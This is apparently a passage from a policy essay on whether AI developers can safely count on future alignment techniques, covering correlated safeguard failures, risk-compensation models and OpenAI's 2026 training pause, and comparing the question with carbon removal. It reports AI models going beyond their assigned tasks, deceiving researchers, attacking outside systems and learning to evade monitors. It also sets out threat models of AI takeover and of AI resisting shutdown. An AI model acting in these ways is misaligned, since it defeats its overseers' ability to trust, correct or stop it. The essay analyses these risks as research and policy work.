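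0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

The second safeguard roughly halves the risk, to 5.3 per cent. If the safeguards failed independently, the second would cut the risk tenfold, to 1 per cent, and a third would cut it to 0.1 per cent. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness hardly helps, since a third lowers the risk only from 5.3 to 5.01 per cent.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If ten safety layers each fail a tenth of the time, the chance that all of them fail at once is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

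To find out which techniques share weaknesses, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three are cheap enough for companies to use widely: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and the weak-to-strong method that Anthropic's agents worked on in April. All three are vulnerable to

- changes in capability: very high capability defeats human feedback, and a sudden jump defeats the other two;
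- models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour;
- narrow training that unexpectedly makes a model misbehave in general, as when researchers trained models to write insecure code;
- tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- models that carry the lessons of alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways.

The second and third methods also fail if AI systems collude. On this analysis, improving weak-to-strong training strengthens a safeguard the developer already has but leaves it with almost the same weaknesses.

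Techniques with different weaknesses exist, but they cost more or are less developed. Dung and Mai think the most promising affordable pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly. It is not yet known whether debate works in practice. Dung and Mai's analysis is also theoretical. It identifies possible weaknesses without estimating how likely they are, so nobody can use it to calculate the chance that all the techniques fail at once.

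Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of the comparison and regard it as a good addition because it works differently from training. This seems right, but monitoring can still fail for the same reasons as the tests that developers use to judge their training. *AI safety at the frontier* describes research in which models trained on documents about monitors or test design learned to evade monitors and also scored as safer on benchmarks. A developer would see better test results and fewer alarms from a model that deserved less trust. Using a model to monitor another copy of itself, as in the August study, creates a similar risk of shared failure.

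### Capability is easier to track than safety

The second question in the capacity test is how fast research will improve the backstop. For AI, that rate matters only relative to how fast the danger grows, and developers keep much better records of capability than of progress on the backstop.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Longer tasks need more supervision. Fortune (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's September figures, that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took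 agents four to eight hours.

Progress in pretraining has also sped up. The standard measure is loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, analysed OpenAI's records in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. METR's figure is for loss on OpenAI's own code, and nobody knows how to predict from a fall in loss when models will become dangerous. Task success is a more relevant measure, although a model that can do a three-hour task is still far from being able to run a research programme.

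Alignment has no comparable record. Anthropic's two studies are four months apart, but they used different agents, models and measures, so a PGR of 0.97 in April and a closed gap of 26 to 96 per cent in August don't form a trend. The company publishes deadlines for some safety work, though. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of matching the combined ability of all the outside participants in its reward programme to find jailbreaks. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, 12 weeks early. This is progress on preventing people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons, which is a different problem from a model's own misbehaviour.

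Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Those figures would help outsiders see whether safety work gets its share of the speed-up from using AI in research, but they would not measure how well aligned the resulting models are.

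A technique that starts out behind can arrive in time only if AI speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up capabilities research. The August study gives some reason for hope, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. But Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days. An agent testing one idea at a time could run 1,440 half-hour experiments in a month, but only 10 that took three days each.

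Pachocki similarly worries that progress on alignment that carries over to new situations may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough. He expects general progress in AI to depend more and more on whether developers can trust their monitoring.

Monitoring is not improving, even slowly. OpenAI runs its standard monitorability tests on successive models, which makes them the closest thing alignment has to a regular record of capacity, and GPT-6 Astra scored lower than the models before it. OpenAI also found that better pretraining helps models reason without writing, and METR found that pretraining is accelerating. The growth rate in the capacity test assumes that a backstop will stay at least as good as it is now while people wait for it to improve, and monitoring may not meet that assumption.

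## Whether the prospect of better safety makes developers take more risk

Even an accurate forecast about alignment techniques could do harm if it leads developers to build dangerous systems sooner. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because an activity has become safer. This can happen without moral hazard, since a driver who speeds up after fitting better brakes may still expect to bear the consequences of a crash.

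Researchers disagree about how often safety measures lead people to take more risk. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that people drove more aggressively under mandatory seat-belt laws, which cancelled part of the benefit. Lean, however, writes that nobody has found such a link. AI developers might respond more strongly than drivers do, because they have rivals to beat and much of the harm would fall on other people.

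### How far a developer goes

Suppose a company is deciding how capable a system to deploy. More capability brings in more revenue, with diminishing returns, but also makes a disaster more likely. The company adds capability until the next increase would raise expected losses as much as revenue.

Let a system of capability c earn 20c − c² billion dollars, and let the chance of a disaster be ac², where a measures how dangerous the technology is. If a disaster would cost the company itself L billion dollars, its expected profit is

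20c − c² − aLc²

which is highest when

c = 10 / (1 + aL)

A safer technique lowers a, so the company chooses a higher c. The chance of disaster can then rise or fall. Suppose a disaster would do $2 trillion of damage in total, and a new alignment technique halves a from 0.002 to 0.001.

| Share of the damage the company bears | Capability, before and after | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after |
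|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0, then 3.3 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 3.3, then 5.0 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 8.3, then 9.1 | 13.9% | 8.3% |

A company that would bear all the damage limits the capability of its systems mainly for fear of a disaster. When the technique halves the danger at each level of capability, the company increases capability by two thirds, and the overall chance of disaster rises. The extra risk is still worth taking, because revenue minus expected damage rises from $20 billion to $33 billion and the company bears all the damage itself.

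If outsiders bear half the damage, their expected loss rises from $22 billion to $25 billion even though the technique works as intended. They are therefore worse off unless they share in the benefits.

If outsiders bear 95 per cent of the losses, the company is already close to the most profitable level of capability and has little room to go further, so the technique cuts the chance of disaster by about two fifths. But the risk is much higher than in the other cases, with or without the technique. Even with it, the system earns $99 billion and causes $165 billion in expected damage. Leaving the losses to outsiders makes the company much more reckless, but it also makes a safer technique less likely to backfire.

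In this example, the technique raises the chance of disaster if the company bears more than about 35 per cent of the damage. That figure depends heavily on how quickly the returns to capability diminish. If revenue rose in proportion to capability, halving the danger would double the chance of disaster, whatever share the company bore. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer.

### Competition between developers

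The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model of competing companies. It starts with a curve showing the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a company can make its system safer without losing performance, or accept more risk and gain performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that companies trying to beat their rivals may keep trading safety for performance until the entire safety gain is gone.

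The exception is a company at a performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. For that company, any safety improvement reduces risk, as in the last row of the table. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety. Companies that are already fairly careful may respond to a small improvement by becoming more reckless, and only the largest improvements are sure to make them safer.

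In this model, total risk can end up higher than before the breakthrough only if the technique works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The example above also assumes that the technique halves the danger at every level of capability, so the increases in its first two rows are similarly doubtful. A company that knows a technique will fail on stronger systems has less reason to build them.

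*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a safety gain a race between labs would offset. In its scenario, three labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that gets there earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, but each lab considers only the part of the danger it adds that falls on itself.

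In Gan's main scenario, the labs use half their computing power to make AI more capable, finish in 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the labs did not react, the chance would fall to 63 per cent. But the labs react by raising the share they use for capability to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across all the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain.

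The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would spend half their computing power on capability, which means these figures are not forecasts. But the model shows that substantial risk compensation can still leave most of a safety gain intact.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that faster safety progress can make developers more careful. In their model, safety advances at a steady rate and two firms choose how fast to develop AI. There is no danger as long as neither firm gets ahead of safety. When safety advances faster, a firm can grow quickly without getting ahead of it, so the firm gives up less by not racing.

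In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at rate α, and each unit its rival gains lowers that profit at rate β. The firms can keep to the safe pace only if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

and an all-out race can continue only if

λ ≤ (1 − g)α

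When α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.45, the outcome depends on how fast safety advances. If it advances at half the firms' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. λ is below both, so the firms race. If it advances at four fifths of their top speed, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4. λ is then above both, so the firms move at the safe pace.

The two models differ partly because each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share and sticks to it, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond. A firm has less reason to abandon the safe pace if its rival would notice and start racing too. That restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide their most capable systems for a while, as internal deployment allows.

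Few experiments have tested how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference.

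In their later analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. If developers are similarly insensitive to the size of the danger, a safer technique would not lead them to take much more risk. But the players risked only their own winnings, and none received a safety technique.

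### Techniques that exist and techniques that people expect

An existing technique reduces the danger and also encourages a developer to deploy a more capable system. An expected technique can encourage this too, but it can't reduce the danger until it arrives. Suppose each company in the table deploys the system it would choose with the new technique, but the technique never arrives.

- The company that bears all the damage faces a 2.2 per cent chance of disaster, up from 0.8.
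- The company that bears half faces 5.0 per cent, up from 2.2.
- The company that bears 5 per cent faces 16.5 per cent, up from 13.9.

Risk rises in all three cases, including the one where a working technique would have reduced it. Evidence that real safety improvements are beneficial overall therefore doesn't show that it is safe to act on an improvement that is only expected.

Safety research can also make AI more dangerous before producing a working technique. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that a researcher can improve a model's score on a safety test by making the model generally more capable. This can bring the danger sooner even if nobody has become more willing to take risks.

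But expecting a safety technique is also a reason to wait for it. Delaying a system by two years makes it much safer if a good method arrives in that time, but has no benefit if no method is coming. In Gan's model, labs that learn nothing about safety over time have no reason to slow down, even if they could all agree to do so, because delay only prolongs their exposure to the systems they already have.

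*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds a similar problem with a rule that slows development to keep the danger below a set ceiling. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as expected, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because a small danger that lasts for many months can add up to more than a large, brief one. Such results favour speed partly because of what they assume about the end of the race. Gan, for example, assumes that the danger is over once AI surpasses human scientists.

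The same forecast can therefore lead a developer to hurry or to wait, and competition affects which it chooses. In the main scenario of Gan's model, competing labs accept a month's delay only if it reduces the danger 33 times as much as it would have to if they decided together.

### The climb to Armageddon

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety measures could do harm even if developers never become less careful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so the fall could kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

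The argument about AI has four premises:

1. An AI system will at some point suffer a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the outcome people should expect.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, at the time of its first failure.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

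It follows that people should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise they would give up. Risk compensation would help make premise 3 true, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If safety measures only postpone failure while developers continue at their usual pace, the system that eventually fails will be more capable.

#### Preventing the failure

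An optimist can reject premise 1 by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because safety depends on fallible people and devices and gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while a powerful system can do damage without any precision. AI could help with safety, but if its abilities to protect and to harm grow together, even a brief imbalance could be catastrophic.

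These are good reasons to expect that safety will never be perfect, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 10 per cent every year, failure is almost certain within 50 years. But if the chance starts at 10 per cent and halves each year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19 per cent, although the yearly risk never reaches zero.

A falling chance of failure may still not be enough to limit the total expected damage. If the chance halves each year while the damage from a failure doubles, the expected damage is the same every year and the total keeps growing. The optimist then needs even faster progress on safety, or a limit to how bad a failure can be. Cappelen and colleagues are not sure there is a limit, since an AI system might do worse things to people than kill them.

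Premise 1 would also be false if developers could reliably stop at a safe level. In *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objects that the main safety measure people are arguing for is a pause, which works quite differently from a climber's chalk. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers four ways humanity might survive, two of which involve a plateau in AI development.

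#### Softening the fall

Another reply is that premise 2 is false because people can limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that repairing damage is usually harder than causing it. They also worry that such measures could make the timing of a failure less predictable. Suppose a failure would do 1 unit of damage in year 0, and that this doubles every year. A failure in year 5 does 32 units of damage, but a failure equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8 does 130 on average, although the average date is the same.

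They concede that handles fixed to the rock would make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she slipped, so she might be right to use them even if they let her climb higher.

Many AI safeguards can both stop an attack before it succeeds and limit the damage if it has already begun. OpenAI's new monitoring system, for example, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work.

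#### Looking beyond the first failure

One could also accept that safety may make the first failure worse but deny that only the first failure matters. One argument is that AI's benefits could outweigh even a catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues consider too speculative to rely on. Another is that people learn more from a serious failure than from a trivial one. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if safety makes one failure worse, it makes every later failure worse too. This response is weak because it assumes that people behave the same way after learning from a failure.

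Cappelen and colleagues also consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is a larger one, but it reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that saving the village is right in this case. They say AI is less clear-cut, since the later disasters may not be inevitable and an early one might help prevent them. Safety measures might also attract funding and so bring a final disaster forward.

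The main gap in the argument is that an AI developer may well carry on after a small failure, whereas an injured climber goes home. If the developer carries on, withholding safety measures leads to both the small failure and the large one. The argument succeeds only if an early failure would stop developers or make them much more careful.

The comparison to chalk is more convincing as a warning about particular techniques. Training that fixes small, visible faults but leaves a rare and serious one does resemble chalk, because it removes the failures that might have made developers stop.

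### What OpenAI did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents had attacked outside systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

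OpenAI delayed its own work to put safeguards in place first, and it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers simply trust a later fix to protect them.

But OpenAI was also following an existing rule. It had early evidence that the then-unreleased Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. How it acted under that rule is weak evidence of what it would do without one. In February, Anthropic had softened its own promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

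Anthropic's response to OpenAI's pause looks more like risk compensation. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. A company that thinks its systems are safer has less reason to stop. This is sensible if Anthropic is right about its safeguards, but otherwise its confidence has led it to skip a precaution.

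#### Where the computing power went

On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure computer systems. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week, while that allotted to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. OpenAI calculates that the increase offset about 85 per cent of the Astra-class decline.

These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some work to other models, and that staff described doing so. It expects computing power to shift to other uses whenever a company introduces new controls.

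The offset in risk may differ from the 85 per cent offset in computing power. If an hour of work on the other models was a tenth as dangerous as an hour on Astra, the shift would have restored only 8.5 per cent of the danger that the restrictions removed. If the other work was helping to build an equally dangerous successor, the shift might have restored much more. OpenAI did not publish what researchers used the extra computing power for, and the comparison covers only one week.

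The shift also differs from risk compensation because it came from a restriction rather than a safety improvement. But it shows that slowing one model does not necessarily slow a company's research as a whole, so a pause on a single system is poor evidence that a developer has become more cautious overall.

#### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI confirmed at the end of September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety standards, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

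OpenAI was evidently unwilling to release that model and repair it later. But it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month, and in *The work now within reach* it called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned" model. With a strong product already on sale, OpenAI had less to lose by withholding another. A model that deceives people and ignores instructions is also a bad product, so we can't tell from the decision how much weight OpenAI gives to harm to people other than its customers.

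### How researchers could test the claim

None of these models or cases isolates the effect of expecting better safety. To isolate it, researchers would have to change what developers expect from future techniques without changing present ones, and see whether developers train or deploy more capable systems sooner. OpenAI's conduct is not enough to identify the effect, because nobody knows what the company would have done that summer if it had expected alignment research to fail.

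Researchers could test this by giving staff at AI companies randomly assigned forecasts of alignment progress and asking which systems they would approve for deployment. Climate researchers have run similar experiments on the public. The people who make the real decisions might be unwilling to take part, and even if they did, their answers might not match what they would do under commercial pressure.

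Another approach is to look for moments when expectations changed suddenly, as they may have after Anthropic's August results on automated alignment research. Researchers could compare companies' training plans and release dates before and after such results, although they would need several cases to separate the effect from that of new chips or a rival's launch. OpenAI's figures on computing power are the right kind of data, but they show how the company responded to a new restriction. A test of risk compensation would need the same figures for the weeks around a safety advance.

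## Where the comparison with carbon removal holds and where it fails

The case for postponing emission cuts has the same basic form as the case for deploying AI before anyone knows how to align it. Somebody gains now, through cheap energy or revenue from a new model, while the harm comes later and falls partly on other people. Both plans depend on a technique that has never worked at the scale required. Outsiders also struggle to check the promise, because a government that plans to capture carbon dioxide in 2050 can't break its word before then, and a developer can go on expecting an alignment breakthrough indefinitely.

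The two cases have enough in common that it is fair to apply the capacity test to AI developers. But alignment techniques and carbon removal work differently, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion.

| | Carbon removal | Alignment techniques | What the difference means for relying on a later fix in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tonnes, against an estimated need | Separate test scores, no agreed target | Riskier |
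| Partial success | Each tonne reduces warming | One remaining flaw may cause the whole loss | Riskier for the worst harms |
| Timing | Works after the emission | Sometimes has to come first | Safer only while people can withdraw the model |
| Source of the fix | Emitting doesn't produce removal | Stronger AI may help with the research | Safer, if people have time to use the help |
| Effect of growth | Warming weakens some natural carbon stores | Scaling weakens some monitoring | Riskier |
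| Pace | Decades of building | Developers can copy software quickly | Safer, if they can tell that it works |
| Alternatives | Clean energy provides the same service | Waiting postpones the benefit | Waiting costs more |

### Measuring the shortfall

People who rely on carbon removal can at least say how much of it the world needs. In an October 2026 summary that appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) said that returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide this century. That is a little over 4 gigatonnes a year if spread evenly from now on. Critics can compare that figure with what forests and machines remove today.

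The figure is less exact than it looks. *Implications of possible interpretations of ‘greenhouse gas balance’ in the Paris Agreement* cites research suggesting that carbon stored in land may have to be discounted by up to half, partly because it can escape again. *The Effects of Carbon Dioxide Removal on the Carbon Cycle* explains that removal also causes the oceans and land to release some of the carbon dioxide they have absorbed, so the amount in the air falls by less than the amount removed.

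The amount of carbon removal needed is also uncertain. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) ran a single emissions path, which reached net zero in 2060, through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model. In the middle half of the results, returning to 1.5°C by 2100 required anywhere from no net removal to 400 gigatonnes. They therefore argue that the world should be able to remove several hundred gigatonnes in case warming is worse than expected. A plan that uses all the available removal to reach net zero has none left to deal with that extra warming. A developer whose safeguards are barely adequate for the model it expects has a similar problem if training produces a more capable one.

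These corrections are all measured in tonnes, so a regulator could turn them into a debt. In *The Carbon Removal Obligation*, Bednar (2025) proposes that a company that emits a tonne should have to remove a tonne by a fixed date, with a regulated financial firm responsible if the company defaults. Bednar's rough calculation assumes the world adds 20 gigatonnes of this debt a year for 25 years. Removing those 500 gigatonnes at $100 to $500 a tonne would cost $50 trillion to $250 trillion, or 28 to 139 per cent of the world's annual output in 2050.

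Nobody could write a contract like this for alignment, because there is no unit for measuring the risk a developer would have to remove later. A developer can promise to spend money or to reach a score on a test, but the public couldn't tell from either promise how much danger will remain. Alignment techniques may still work better than air capture, but a developer who relies on them too heavily is harder to catch.

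### When the fix only partly works

Five years of emissions at the present rate add about 200 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide to the air and about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to UNEP. If removal eventually takes out 100 gigatonnes instead of a promised 200, it falls short of the plan but still undoes roughly half of that warming.

Like carbon removal, some alignment techniques help in proportion to how well they work. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice half as often, about half as many people receive it. Partial success was less reassuring in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against tricking people into helping them, but still did other things that were outside their task and contrary to the values they had learned. Their training ruled out one method of attack but left others available.

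Partial success is worth least when a single failure can cause the entire loss. Suppose a system gets 1,000 separate opportunities to do something catastrophic, and takes each one with probability p. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^1000

If p, the chance of catastrophe at each opportunity, is 1 per cent, catastrophe is practically certain over 1,000 independent opportunities. A technique that cuts p to 0.1 per cent still leaves a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe, and another tenfold improvement lowers it to about 10 per cent. By contrast, removing nine tenths of the excess carbon leaves about a tenth of the excess warming.

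In practice, one hidden flaw might create most of these opportunities. The overall risk would then be lower than the formula gives, but a technique that missed the flaw would hardly reduce that risk.

Schleussner and colleagues warn that exceeding 1.5°C makes abrupt changes in the Earth system more likely, so a shortfall in carbon removal could do more damage than its size suggests. Even so, most of the benefit of removal doesn't depend on completing it, whereas protection against a catastrophic AI failure might depend on a complete fix.

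Complete success at alignment would also solve only part of the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- a misaligned system could take over;
- a person or group could use an obedient system to seize power;
- a country could start a war to stop a rival from building such a system;
- a series of disruptions could add up to the collapse of society;
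- people could hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer have control.

Better alignment directly addresses only the first. Aligned systems might help with the others, but a model that does exactly what its user wants is no protection against a malicious user. Carbon removal matches its problem more closely because it removes the gas that causes the damage.

### Repairing the damage afterwards

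A cut in emissions has to happen when and where somebody would otherwise have emitted, but removal can take place decades later on another continent, as Bednar points out. Only this flexibility makes it possible to postpone cuts.

Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that warming above 1.5°C is now unavoidable, and that even on the best remaining path, temperatures would peak at around 1.7 to 1.8°C mid-century. The chance of then returning to 1.5°C by 2100 is only about 50 per cent. An earlier UNEP report, which Eos quotes, calls this path "simply the best remaining option", not a preferable one. Expected carbon removal may not have caused the delay in cutting emissions, but the world now depends on it much more than if emissions had fallen earlier, and the newer removal methods are still tiny in scale.

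#### What a return to 1.5°C would restore

Much of the damage may be reversible. *Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions* notes that in climate models many changes largely reverse after carbon removal, if warming hasn't crossed certain thresholds. The exceptions are slow-responding parts of the Earth, such as the deep ocean and permafrost (ground that normally stays frozen all year).

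Sea level is among the slowest parts of the climate to respond to changes in temperature. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 centimetres to the rise by 2300, on top of about 80 centimetres that would happen anyway. Gradually lowering the temperature still avoids about 40 centimetres of rise by 2300, compared with holding it at its peak.

Bednar uses a simple equation for harms of this kind. Let H be the harm so far, E(T) the level it would eventually reach at temperature T, and τ a measure of how slowly it responds. Then

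dH/dt = (E(T) − H) / τ

Suppose that a certain amount of warming would eventually raise the sea by 100 centimetres, and that τ is 500 years. After 50 years the sea has risen by 9.5 centimetres. If removal then returned the temperature to its starting point, the sea would still be 8.6 centimetres above its original level 50 years later. Real ice sheets may recover even more slowly.

Bednar also modelled what happens if emissions fall more slowly than planned, if removal is limited, or if both happen. The total removal needed to stabilise sea level and permafrost hardly changed, at a median of just under 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon. The setbacks mainly made the damage greater and harder to predict. For these slow harms, extra removal later can do little to make up for a delay.

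Other losses are more immediate. In *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways*, Meyer, Bentley and colleagues (2022) studied more than 30,000 species and found that if warming temporarily exceeded 2°C, the danger would arrive suddenly but fade only gradually. In *Temporary Warming, Lasting Losses*, Schongart, Schwarz and colleagues (2025) warn that the economic damage may be irreversible within this century. Carbon removal also can't bring back people who die in heatwaves during the overshoot.

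#### Models that people can and can't withdraw

A model that runs only on its developer's computers is much easier to withdraw than carbon dioxide. The developer can switch it off in minutes, or replace it with a better-aligned version once it has one. Relying on a later fix is therefore more reasonable in AI than in climate policy, as long as the developer notices the problem and is willing to lose the revenue. But withdrawing a model only prevents further harm. It doesn't recover data that an agent has already stolen, just as returning to 1.5°C of warming doesn't immediately lower sea levels.

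Once people have downloaded or stolen a model, nobody can take back all the copies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can stop a major operation by a powerful state. In 2025 they put AI companies at level two or three, and thought that reaching the top two levels would take far more than a few months' work.

An alignment technique that arrives two years later can protect only the copies of a model whose owners install it, and someone who stole a copy may not want to. Carbon removal doesn't have this weakness, because a machine in Iceland can offset a tonne of carbon dioxide from a power station in India without the station owner's cooperation.

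Some AI failures might make a later fix impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the concern that a badly designed system could resist human control and seek power. If it succeeded, its developers could no longer retrain it or turn it off, so the alignment technique would have to work before the system had a chance to resist. A company can therefore reasonably plan to repair a model later only if it is confident that it will still be able to retrain the model or shut it down.

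### Whether scaling can produce its own remedy

The most important difference in favour of relying on future alignment techniques is that stronger AI gives researchers something new to study and may be able to do some of their work. Burning coal may create wealth that a government could spend on carbon removal, but it doesn't teach anyone how to remove carbon dioxide.

Pachocki calls progress on alignment "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. He gives the example of training models to produce answers that people prefer, which was essential to the first AI assistants. This training made models both better behaved and more useful.

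Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede for the sake of argument that progress on alignment mostly comes from progress in AI. Slowing AI development would then also slow alignment research, and so bring less benefit than one might expect. Their main reply is that a faster race leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models, and to use it in safety research, before a stronger one replaces it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation.

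This holds even if each generation is a much better researcher than the last. Suppose four generations do 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of safety research per month, and then a fifth, dangerous generation arrives.

| | A new generation every 12 months | A new generation every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research done by month 24 | 36 units | 90 units |
| Safety research done when the fifth generation arrives | 180 units | 90 units |

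The two developers have done equal amounts of safety research up to month 6. The faster one is then ahead until month 24, but when it reaches the dangerous generation, it has done only half as much research as the slower one will have done when it gets there. Which comparison matters depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the developer's own next model, the slower pace is safer. If another company will build a dangerous model on the same date whatever this developer does, the faster pace could be safer, provided this developer can turn its research into protection for other people.

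The example assumes that the share of effort devoted to safety stays the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to reduce it, because competitors put more of their people and AI systems to work on capability. People still decide how to divide this effort. Fortune reports that OpenAI's staff set its research priorities and delegate very little high-level planning to agents. Stronger AI therefore makes more safety research possible, but people have to choose to use it for that.

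#### Research that works only if somebody can stop

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a model by Joe Carlsmith that compares a developer's safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, with its capability frontier, the level it has reached. Safety research raises the safety range, and ordinary AI research raises the capability frontier. When the frontier is about to pass the safety range, the developer has to slow down or stop.

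Much safety research tries to find out when that point is near. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for signs of deception and forecast what the next generation of models will be able to do. This work reduces the danger only if somebody acts on the results, which is harder when developers are competing to move fast.

A carbon removal plant takes carbon dioxide out of the air whether or not anyone cuts emissions, but an audit that finds a hidden fault in a model prevents no harm if the company deploys the model anyway. A company therefore cannot expect this part of alignment research to provide the fix while refusing to slow down.

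#### Is it progress on safety or on capability?

If progress in safety and progress in capabilities are intertwined, researchers may also confuse them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, and checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks.

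Many of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. MT-Bench, for example, was meant to measure alignment with human preferences. It uses an AI judge to grade a model's answers to 80 questions with follow-ups. Its scores had a 78.7 per cent correlation with the capability score, where 100 per cent would mean that both ranked the models in the same order, and a 79.8 per cent correlation with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore have improved its "alignment" score just by training a larger model.

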